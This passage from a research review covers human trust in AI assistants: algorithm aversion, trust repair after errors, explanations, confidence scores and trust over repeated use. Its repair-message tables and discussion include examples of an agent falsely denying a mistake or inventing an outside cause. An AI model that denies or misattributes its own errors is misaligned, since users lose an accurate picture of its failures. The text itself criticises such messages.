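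The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. The effect was weaker in two studies on airline passenger numbers, where the human forecasters' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the smaller of these two studies, the effect was not significant among people who had seen the model do better.

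In the first study, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may be lenient with themselves. The fourth study avoids this problem by using a stranger instead. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger's. The drop was 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, a modest extra penalty for the machine, even though its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average and the stranger's by 27.

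Before they see any mistakes, people often trust a machine more than a human. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70). *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) reports that people about to start a calculation task trusted an AI partner more than a human one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even for forecasts of songs' popularity and romantic attraction. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

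The same person can therefore show algorithm appreciation before seeing an error and algorithm aversion afterward. But not everyone starts out preferring the algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up to their 2015 study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Users of language models can nearly always edit the output, so the 2015 result may overstate how readily they would abandon an assistant.

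The experiment by Anthis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. As the tool's failure rate rose from 10% to 50%, the average bid fell only from 27 to 21 cents. If people abandoned a machine after a few mistakes, they would have bid far less. But the experiment did not include a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have forgiven a person more.

### From short experiments to everyday tools

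In most of these studies, as in the drone and memory experiments, participants learned of each error immediately. In one example of their feedback, Freel and colleagues even called the error "a very minor misclassification". A developer whose agent deletes a file may take weeks to learn whether the deletion mattered. The stakes in the military scenarios were also imaginary. A real false alarm could reduce trust far more than a severe one in a survey, or less if colleagues catch it in time.

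The participants were also new to the tool, having seen 10 to 15 examples. If trust settles with experience, as it does in the Beta model, the same mistake should reduce trust less after a year of daily use. On the other hand, the experiments keep people in contact with the system after it fails. Tolmeijer and colleagues invited everyone back and paid a bonus for returning. Even so, when the assistant was wrong in every session, the share of people asking for help fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Outside an experiment, someone who gives up on an assistant after a bad first week will not see it improve, so their low opinion of it can last indefinitely.

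Dreyfuss and Raux came closest to measuring everyday use, because they recorded whether the parents went on to use Dewey. At the end of the survey, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) then used it. Unreasonable mistakes, which reduced trust more in the survey, also put more people off using the chatbot afterwards, but with so few users the size of that effect is very uncertain.

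## How trust recovers after a mistake

Someone who keeps using an assistant after a mistake may trust it again just because it works well afterwards. The assistant may also apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Researchers use the term "trust repair" for anything a system says or does after an error to restore trust. In many experiments the system apologises and then works correctly, so trust could rise for either reason. To separate the two, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same outputs without the apology.

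### Recovery through correct answers

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall. Trust fell immediately after the error and rose logarithmically afterward, quickly at first and then more slowly. Trust in the model recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, and some participants still expressed distrust after a long run of correct answers.

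Each participant also had one of three aids: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Since everyone had an aid, the experiment cannot show whether the aids helped. The simplest explanation is that trust recovered mainly because the system gave 17 correct answers after the error.

The Beta model predicts a curve of roughly this shape. The user from the earlier examples, with *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *s* = 1 and *f* = 4, reaches 0.71 after two correct answers and drops to 0.45 after the error. The next correct answer adds 0.045 to trust, and the last of the 17 correct answers after the error adds only 0.008. Trust returns to 0.71 after ten correct answers and ends at 0.79, compared with 0.92 for a user whose 20 answers were all correct. We would therefore expect recovery to slow and some distrust to remain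 in a person who simply keeps count of correct and wrong answers. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but 20 questions are too few to show that.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which correct answers alone restored only part of the lost trust. In it, 300 people judged an AI's labels for pictures of either shapes or animals. Half of the pictures showed familiar things, such as triangles or cats, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. The others showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, and nobody told participants the right answers. The AI correctly labelled 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

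On a seven-point scale, trust fell between the first and second phases from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Participants who received no message regained only some of this trust in the last phase, although the AI was again as accurate as at the start. Their caution was reasonable if they were judging the AI on its whole record, since it had been right only 60% of the time overall, and excessive only if they had good reason to think that the bad phase would not return.

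### What each message could change

A message might give the user such a reason. In a review of research on robots, Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual forms of trust repair: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Other researchers also study messages that blame an outside cause or announce an update to the model. For a coding agent that has deleted the wrong file, the messages might look like this:

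| Message | Example | What the user might come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I deleted that file." | The agent recognises the mistake and means well |
| Explanation | "The folder name contained a space, so the command hit the wrong folder." | The mistake has a known cause and will recur only in similar cases |
| Promise | "I will check folder names before deleting anything." | The agent will behave differently from now on |
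| Denial | "That was the correct file." | There was no mistake |
| Outside cause | "Your script supplied the wrong folder name." | There was a mistake, but the agent did not cause it |
| Model update | "A new version of the model is now running." | The old error rate no longer applies |

In the Beta model, a user who believes a denial adds nothing to *b*, the running total of bad experience. A user who believes the explanation may count the failure only against commands that involve folder names with spaces. A user who learns of an update has reason to shrink both totals, because the old record describes the assistant before the update. A bare apology gives no reason to change either total, since an agent that apologizes may be just as likely to delete another file.

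Apologies often contain more than regret. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible components: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer to fix the damage, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, note that people use apologies to exchange information as well as give emotional support. Two experiments on apologies may therefore test quite different messages.

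### Experiments with AI assistants

Pareek and colleagues tested four of these messages, each on a separate group, just before the last phase of their experiment. A fifth group read nothing. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so any difference in trust must come from the messages or from chance. Their published comparisons, which allow for each person's earlier trust, imply these differences from the group that read nothing:

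| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The model update raised trust above its level in the first phase. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as substantially effective, but the evidence for this is weaker. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but they do not list its advantage over no message as significant.

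Participants' comments help explain the order. Some thought the apology showed regret, while others replied that an AI has no feelings. This fits a result in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, where apologies and denials worked better on people who attributed more conscious experience to a robot. Some participants found promises empty because they assumed the AI had already been doing its best. The denial struck people as deceptive because they had watched the AI mislabel common shapes, and one asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!" A denial might be more convincing, but could also do the most harm, when the user cannot verify the error.

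*Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) compared apologies with explanations in a simulated online shop, where 357 people used a customer-service chatbot that misunderstood a request or failed to understand it. The chatbot then apologised, asked the user for help, offered alternative interpretations to choose from, or gave a "local explanation", which showed how much different parts of the request had contributed to its answer. All of these except asking for help raised trust compared with no repair, and the apology raised it about as much as the alternatives and the explanation did. Asking for help may have failed because it left the user to find the chatbot's mistake.

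Konopka and Wiesche later ran an experiment with 261 people that also recorded whether participants kept using the chatbot. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, human-like and technical messages again restored trust about equally, but technical messages led to significantly more continued use. Perhaps the technical messages, unlike an apology, gave users something they could act on to get what they had come for.

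In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. Participants trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and early messages tended to work better than late ones. Timing may matter more in building than in conversation, because a builder who learns of a wrong instruction ten steps late may have to take the car apart instead of moving one brick.

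An experiment on investment advice seems to offer strong evidence for explanations, but its figures do not support that conclusion. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds three rounds of hypothetical advice, from either an AI or a human expert. In the second round, about two thirds of them learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of this group then read an explanation of the loss, the limits of the advice and how to interpret later recommendations. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was:

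| Group | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Trust rose more between the second and third rounds among people who read the explanation, and Han and Ko conclude from this that the explanation helped. But the two groups that received bad advice finished only 0.02 points apart, so the group that read the explanation must have had lower trust in the second round. Participants gave their second rating before they read the explanation, so it cannot have caused that gap. A group that scores low by chance tends to rise again without help, which may explain the larger rise.

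The same figures are better evidence that correct advice restores trust. Trust ended at least as high as it began in every group, so one more good recommendation was enough to undo the effect of the bad one. Trust might have recovered more slowly if participants had had real savings at stake. Those who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and gained more afterwards.

### Accepting and shifting blame

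Evidence conflicts on whether an assistant regains more trust by accepting blame or by pointing to an outside cause. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants rated agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. Pareek and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which agents with a human-like appearance regained more trust by blaming themselves, while those with a machine-like appearance regained more by blaming something else. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* suggests more generally that a message works when it assigns blame the way users expect.

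That rule might explain why the model update did so well. Pareek and colleagues suggest that it implied a cause for the errors, a faulty earlier model, without denying them. But whether the stated cause is true matters more than whether users find it acceptable. If the developer's script did supply the wrong folder name, the agent should point this out, because the developer needs to fix the script. If the agent invented that cause, the developer will waste time on the script and overlook the real fault.

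### Repeated mistakes

A user may accept an apology for one mistake but doubt it after the next. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (summarised in a University of Michigan news release), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. The robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored trust after three mistakes, and Robert told the World Economic Forum (2023) that there might be a limit to how far trust can recover.

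It is unclear whether there is anything special about three mistakes. In an earlier University of Michigan experiment with 164 people, a robot picked ten boxes, a few of them wrong. Under the Beta model, the example user's trust would fall from 0.60 to 0.42 after three wrong boxes and seven right ones. Returning to 0.60 would take 18 correct boxes in total, 11 more than the seven the user saw. In an experiment that short, trust would normally not recover fully even if people were willing to forgive any number of mistakes.

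The decline may not be steady either. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert (CPS-VO archive), with 100 people and again three mistakes, how well each message worked depended on people's prior attitudes towards robots. Relative to those attitudes, the messages were most effective after the second mistake. The effectiveness of promises depended most on attitude, perhaps because a promise offers no evidence and listeners have to rely on what they already think of robots.

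Users are right to stop accepting apologies from a robot that keeps failing, because each new mistake shows that the last apology did not predict an improvement. Esterwood similarly advises designers to make sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to regain trust. Otherwise, he warns, the loss of trust may be permanent. Robert adds that people may work around the robot and perform worse as a result.

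### Why the results conflict

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, found three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, try to explain such mixed results with a theory of persuasion from social psychology. According to this theory, people who have the time and motivation weigh what a message says, and the resulting change in attitude lasts. People who are busy or uninterested respond to simple cues such as a regretful tone, and the effect soon fades.

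An apology should then work briefly, even if the user is busy, but become less effective with repetition. A detailed explanation should last longer and become more effective when repeated, provided the user has enough attention to spare. Results would also depend on when researchers measure trust. Pak and Rovira apply this idea to a simulated emergency evacuation in which a robot's apologies and promises failed right after its mistake but succeeded when they came later. The later messages were closer to the measurement of trust, so their effect had less time to fade. This would not explain why early messages tended to do better in the LEGO experiment, unless their practical value to the builder outweighed the fading.

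The theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. When an explanation failed in a study of self-driving cars, Pak and Rovira suggested that it might have lacked detail. When apologies failed elsewhere, they suggested that the effect might have worn off. They call their conclusions about past studies "highly speculative". A proper test would assign people a light or heavy workload, give them an apology or an explanation, and measure trust both immediately and days later.

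The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people which of two apologies they preferred. A fictional user had caught a chatbot making a factual error, giving a biased career suggestion or inventing a citation. The chatbot offered a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, or an apology that dwelt on the trouble it had caused the user. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the more emotional apology after the biased suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented citation.

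People can like a chatbot's apology without relying on the chatbot afterwards. Participants never used the chatbot themselves, and in the story Alice always accepted the correction. About two thirds of their comments on whether chatbots resemble people stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. Someone can hold that view and still prefer a considerate message to a curt one, without expecting the next answer to be better. In the later experiment by Konopka and Wiesche, even trust ratings did not predict which messages would keep people using the chatbot.

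Recovery also depends on how many times people use the assistant after the mistake. A developer who reads a coding agent's apology will see dozens more commands the same day, and those commands will either support the apology or undermine it. An experiment that ends with a questionnaire soon after the apology measures only the first impression. In the trivia experiment, people saw many more answers after the error, but all of them were correct, so it did not test how trust responds when an assistant recovers and then fails again.

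### When repair makes calibration worse

Most of these studies treat higher trust after a message as success. It is a success if the mistake had made people more suspicious than the system deserved. But if people had trusted the system too much and the mistake corrected that, a message that restores their earlier trust leads them to overtrust the system again.

The Beta model shows how this could build up over many errors. With *f* = 4 and *s* = 1, trust settles at 0.69 in an assistant that is right 90% of the time and at 0.37 in one that is right 70% of the time. If each apology cancels three quarters of the effect of a failure, *f* falls to 1 and trust settles at 0.90 and 0.70, which may be an improvement for someone who had been overreacting to errors. If each apology cancels the whole effect, trust climbs towards 1 for both assistants, and the user can no longer tell which is better.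 A company that chooses messages by how much trust they restore has no reason to stop at the point where trust matches accuracy.

When a chatbot apologises after every correction, its apologies don't indicate how it will behave in future. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that people often struggle to say sorry, while chatbots apologise readily, including when a user points out an error. A person's apology can give some indication of their future conduct, because admitting fault is unpleasant and they may try to avoid having to do it again.

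In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, trust ended about one point higher after the model update than after the denial, although the AI was equally accurate in both cases. At most one of those levels of trust can be right, and the ratings alone cannot show which was closer. The update was also fictitious, since there was no real model behind the labels. Telling users about a real update would be useful, because past failures may be a poor guide to the new version, but it would mislead them if the update had not fixed the fault.

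To test whether a message improves calibration, researchers would have to let the assistant make more mistakes and count how many right and wrong answers people accept. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a wary user accepts 56 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. After an apology, the user accepts 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The apology has raised trust, but the user now accepts more errors. After a good explanation, the user might accept the same 72 right answers but only 3 wrong ones, because they know where to look for errors. A trust questionnaire could give the same result for both messages.

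None of the comparisons of repair messages described here reports such a count. Pareek and colleagues came closest, because their participants judged every label and the AI continued to make some mistakes after the message. On unfamiliar pictures, participants told right labels from wrong ones only about half the time over the whole experiment, no better than guessing. But the researchers compared the messages only by trust ratings, and nothing in the messages would have helped participants recognise an unfamiliar animal such as a markhor. In the trivia experiment, the AI made no further mistakes after the error, so a participant who accepted every later answer would have been right every time. Han and Ko name decision quality as a subject for future research. Klein and colleagues conclude that telling users about mistakes is important for calibrating trust appropriately, but the result they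 give is a rise in trust, which could make calibration better or worse.

Telling users about mistakes could still improve calibration for a different reason. If an assistant reports an error that the user would have missed, the user can correct the damage and has a more accurate count of the assistant's failures, even if their trust falls as a result.

An honest explanation can also give people a reason to trust a chatbot less. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, the chatbot explained its invented citation by saying that it generates text from patterns in its training data and doesn't check that text, then offered a replacement. A careful reader would look up the new citation before using it, but Alice thanked the chatbot and accepted it. If she had checked the citation because of the explanation, researchers who score messages by how much trust they restore might have counted the explanation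 as a failure.

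## How explanations and confidence displays change trust swings

A system can explain its outputs before it makes a mistake. For example, a coding agent can give a reason for every command it proposes and a percentage for how likely the command is to be right. Designers hope that users will then accept good outputs and reject bad ones.

An explanation could achieve this by helping with checking. If the stated reason is that a command clears old logs from the backup folder, the developer may remember that the folder holds no logs. An explanation could also make an error understandable, so that it costs less trust when it comes to light. Or it could persuade, because a command with a fluent reason attached looks right even when it is wrong. Each of these effects predicts a different pattern over time:

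| Effect of the explanation | Before any visible error | After a visible error | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with checking | Users find errors they would have missed | Trust falls in line with the errors found | Fewer |
| Makes errors understandable | No change in trust | A smaller fall or a faster recovery | As many, or more |
| Persuades | Higher trust from the start | Higher trust until the user has seen enough errors | More |

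The Beta model shows why a trust rating alone cannot separate these effects. In the earlier example, trust settled at 0.83 for a user who noticed half of an agent's errors. Explanations that expose every error would lower that to 0.69. Explanations that halve the weight the user gives to each failure would raise it to 0.90, and explanations so persuasive that the user notices only one error in five would raise it to 0.92. The explanations that expose every error are the most useful but produce the lowest trust, and the other two kinds produce almost the same rating. Researchers therefore also need to know when trust changed and which outputs people accepted.

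### Knowing why a system makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

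The explanation raised the students' trust even in aids that deserved less of it. This fits better with the idea that an error damages trust less when people understand it than with the idea that the students mainly used the explanation to check the aid. Knowing why an aid errs could help with checking, since someone who knows that it mistakes shadows for people can look out for shadows, but that should not have raised trust in the less deserving aids. The added trust is dangerous because a good reason for one mistake doesn't make the next less likely.

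A seven-day experiment in 2021 tracked this effect daily. Each day, 171 people studied a text about a new technology and took a five-question quiz on it. An assistant called PLANT picked out the passages to concentrate on. Participants believed that PLANT was automatic, but the researchers had prepared its recommendations. About half the participants could open a short explanation of how the system worked. On the fourth day, some participants with explanations and some without received a wrong recommendation. Those with explanations then received a notice that one of PLANT's language-processing models had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved. They could also look up which passages PLANT should have recommended.

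Participants rated their trust after every quiz, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages around the mistake were:

| Recommendations | Explanations | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| All correct | No | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Wrong on day 4 | Yes | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Wrong on day 4 | No | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Explanations made no significant difference to trust on the first day, or at any time while PLANT was working correctly. They also did not reduce the drop in trust on day four. On day five, trust rose more in the group with explanations, by 11.4 points compared with 3.9 points in the group without.

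The evidence that an explanation speeds the recovery of trust is somewhat stronger than the researchers concluded, although the two groups had only 46 and 36 people. The researchers hypothesized that trust would increase more with an explanation, and the interaction between explanation and time, which tests this directly, was significant. They concluded that the experiment did not support their hypothesis because the two groups' ratings on day five were not significantly different.

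The explanation itself may not have caused the recovery, because the notice also announced that the fault was fixed. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a similar announcement, of a fictitious model update, restored the most trust. A fairer test would tell one group why the fault occurred and another only that it was fixed. In interviews afterwards, several participants wanted explanations to be available even if they would never open them. Unread explanations can't help with checking, so their value to these participants was reassurance.

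### Human-like explanations of good and bad advice

If explanations mainly persuade, a more persuasive style should increase reliance on bad advice as well as good. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the prison sentences in 20 criminal cases, first on their own and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract.

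Trust rose over the 20 cases when the AI was accurate, and reliance did not decline. Kahr and colleagues found that human-like explanations increased reliance only on the accurate AI, and a replication gave comparable results. An earlier report of the research, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), found that human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but raised it for the accurate AI. In both reports, the change over time came from accuracy, and neither summary of the results mentions explanation style making trust rise or fall faster from case to case.

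The human-like style did not help the inaccurate AI, which is evidence against simple persuasion. However, every participant received an explanation of some kind, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without one. Participants also wrote their own estimate before seeing the advice, and an AI that recommends ten years to someone who has just written two will look wrong however well it explains its answer. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies differ in whether people must decide before seeing the advice, and in whether researchers measure trust by questionnaire or by behavior. Both differences make results on explanations harder to compare.

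### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

When people see the advice immediately, explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants, in groups of about 100, judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as accurate as people working alone. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words from the review or a short argument for the AI's logic answer.

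The explanations did not improve the final decisions. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence score and 88% of the time when they also saw highlighted words. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

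Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case against the AI's answer when it was unsure, by highlighting evidence for its two most likely answers instead of one. People then agreed less often with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because they still had to find the AI's high-confidence mistakes, where they saw evidence for only one answer.

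On average, explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. Participants learned after every review whether they were right, so if the explanations persuaded them only through first impressions, the effect should have weakened as they saw more of the AI's eight mistakes. The published averages don't show whether it did, because they cover the whole session.

### Making it cheaper to check

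Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different reason why explanations often fail. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. For example, highlighted words in a review save little effort because anyone who wants to be sure still has to read the review. An explanation should reduce the number of wrong answers people accept only if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

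One study used mazes, which are useful because a correct path is hard to find but easy to verify. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong exits with the path as without it. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, they accepted significantly fewer with the path. People given the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawing accepted as many wrong exits as people given no explanation. In another version, the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong exits. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than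 when it earned one cent.

These results are evidence against the claim that explanations can only persuade. They also suggest that a language model's written reasoning may be a poor aid to checking because, as with the list of directions, the reader has to follow each step and compare it with the problem. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim is more like the drawn path. But every wrong path in the experiment visibly crossed a wall. If a coding agent misinterprets what a folder contains, its explanation will rest on the same mistake, and the user may see no sign of the error.

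The maze experiments also provide little evidence about trust swings. Vasconcelos and colleagues told participants whether their answers were right during practice, but not in the main task, so that their opinion of the AI would stay the same. In ordinary use, someone who catches more errors would revise their trust, and might then check more or stop using the system.

### Asking users to think first

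Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested such "cognitive forcing functions" in a 2021 experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise. One makes the user wait before the AI's explanation appears. These techniques make it harder to accept an answer without thinking but, unlike the path on the maze, don't make checking easier.

People accepted fewer wrong answers with these prompts, but they also accepted fewer right ones. Some of the benefit therefore came from a general reluctance to follow the AI rather than a better ability to recognise its mistakes. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

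Users' dislike of a prompt that delays them matters more in repeated use than in a single session. A participant will tolerate the delay for the length of an experiment, but a developer who faces it two hundred times a day will look for the setting that turns it off. A company that judges its product by user ratings would also be tempted to remove the prompt, even if it prevents errors.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

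A confidence score takes less effort to read than an explanation, but it helps only if answers with higher scores are more often correct. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to users' trust after the scores have been misleading for a while. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned whether they had judged correctly. The questions had invented premises, so participants could not look up the answers or rely on their own knowledge.

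Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so someone who had worked out the pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. For one group, the AI behaved this way throughout. For another group, it got questions 11 to 15 all wrong with confidence above 70%, then returned to normal.

These five confidently wrong answers reduced bets for the rest of the session. The average bet was about 5 cents in this group and 7 cents in the group that never saw them. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers. After the 40th question, when the AI had been back to normal for at least 20 questions, the results were:

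| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

People who had seen five confidently wrong answers were again judging the AI almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less. They had relearned how to read the score but had not regained the confidence to act on it. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of misleading answers increased, so small differences between the groups probably mean little.

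The bet measures trust in the confidence score more directly than trust in the AI, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat it as a sign of trust in the AI. A participant who is sure that an answer is wrong can bet ten cents on that. This helps explain why another group, which saw five right answers with confidence below 40%, bet less than the group with normal scores, though the effect was weaker than after confidently wrong answers. The Beta model cannot produce this result, because in that model five successes can only raise trust. People seem to track how informative the score is, as well as how often the AI is right.

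Confidence scores that were too low cost participants almost as much money as scores that were too high. After the questions with misleading scores, participants earned 4.2 cents per question if the scores had been too low and 4.0 cents if they had been too high, compared with 5.2 cents for those who had seen only normal scores. An assistant that hedges on everything is therefore not a safe alternative to an overconfident one.

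The loss of trust also spread to other topics. When only the mathematics answers or only the trivia answers were confidently wrong, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. People still partly distinguished between the AI's abilities, which is what Lee and See call specificity.

### Ranges and cautious wording

Assistants can also express uncertainty as a range or in cautious language. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested both with 51 drivers who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber. The drivers used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some saw a single figure, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic one, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. One version with ranges used more cautious wording, describing the estimate as what a driver following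 the schedule would earn on average instead of what "you will earn".

Ranges raised trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to lower it by making the tool's errors more obvious. This is probably because a range changes what counts as an error. A driver who earns $430 in a week would see a prediction of $500 as a miss, but not a prediction of $400 to $600. The drivers' trust and willingness to rely on the tool depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were, so fewer apparent misses would mean smaller falls in trust. This improves calibration if the range reflects the tool's real uncertainty, because the single figure made the tool look less accurate than it was. A range so wide that it could never be wrong would protect trust just as well, but it would be useless for planning.

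More worryingly, cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Perhaps it made the estimate seem more honest, or perhaps drivers no longer read the estimate as a promise. But the wording was the same for every estimate, so it could not show which weeks were riskier.

The same distinction applies to a language model that writes "I'm not certain" in its answers. If the phrase appears mostly in wrong answers, users can learn when to check, as participants in the betting experiment learned from normal scores. If it appears in every answer, it may make users more forgiving of errors without helping them spot any.

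### Which effect the repeated-use studies support

Studies that follow people over time best support the idea that explanations make errors understandable. In the seven-day experiment, explanations made no difference to trust until PLANT made a mistake. Trust then recovered faster with explanations, although the announcement of a fix may have caused the faster recovery. In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing why an aid might err kept people from turning against it when it did. If explanations worked mainly by persuading people, trust in PLANT should have been higher from the first day, and human-like explanations should have helped the inaccurate legal adviser too.

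The evidence that explanations persuade people is stronger for the answers they accept than for the trust they report. The studies with reviews and logic questions showed that explanations can lead people to agree with wrong answers. The seven-day experiment had no comparable measure because it included only one mistake. The evidence that explanations help people check answers comes from maze tasks in which people saw no new outcomes that could change their trust.

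When an agent explains every command, the developer's trust will therefore most likely stay steadier and recover faster after mistakes. That prevents overreactions to harmless errors, but it could also prevent the sharp drop in trust that would have made the developer start reading the commands again. An experiment could test this by planting wrong commands before and after the first visible error and counting how many of them the developer approves with and without explanations.

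## How trust in language-model assistants changes over days and months

Researchers have rarely followed the same users of a language-model assistant for more than one session. Most of the studies that did lasted days or weeks, and several measured how competent or useful the assistant seemed to users instead of how much they trusted it. Someone can find an assistant useful without trusting it, for example because its mistakes are easy to catch.

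### A single writing session

In *Authorship Drift* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues had 302 people write a short essay in up to 30 minutes with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. They sent 4.7 prompts on average. Trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn, while confidence in their own ability fell by about 0.12.

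The gap between the two ratings therefore moved in the model's favour by about one point over a typical session. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, operators tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, so people could rely more on a writing assistant as their self-confidence falls, even if their trust hardly changes. Participants who lost confidence asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady, but it is unclear whether the loss of confidence or the more frequent requests came first.

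Trust stayed stable for 76.5% of participants, rose by two or more points for 15.6% and fell by two or more for only 1%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for the stable group. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because someone who starts at 6 cannot rise by two points when the maximum is 7.

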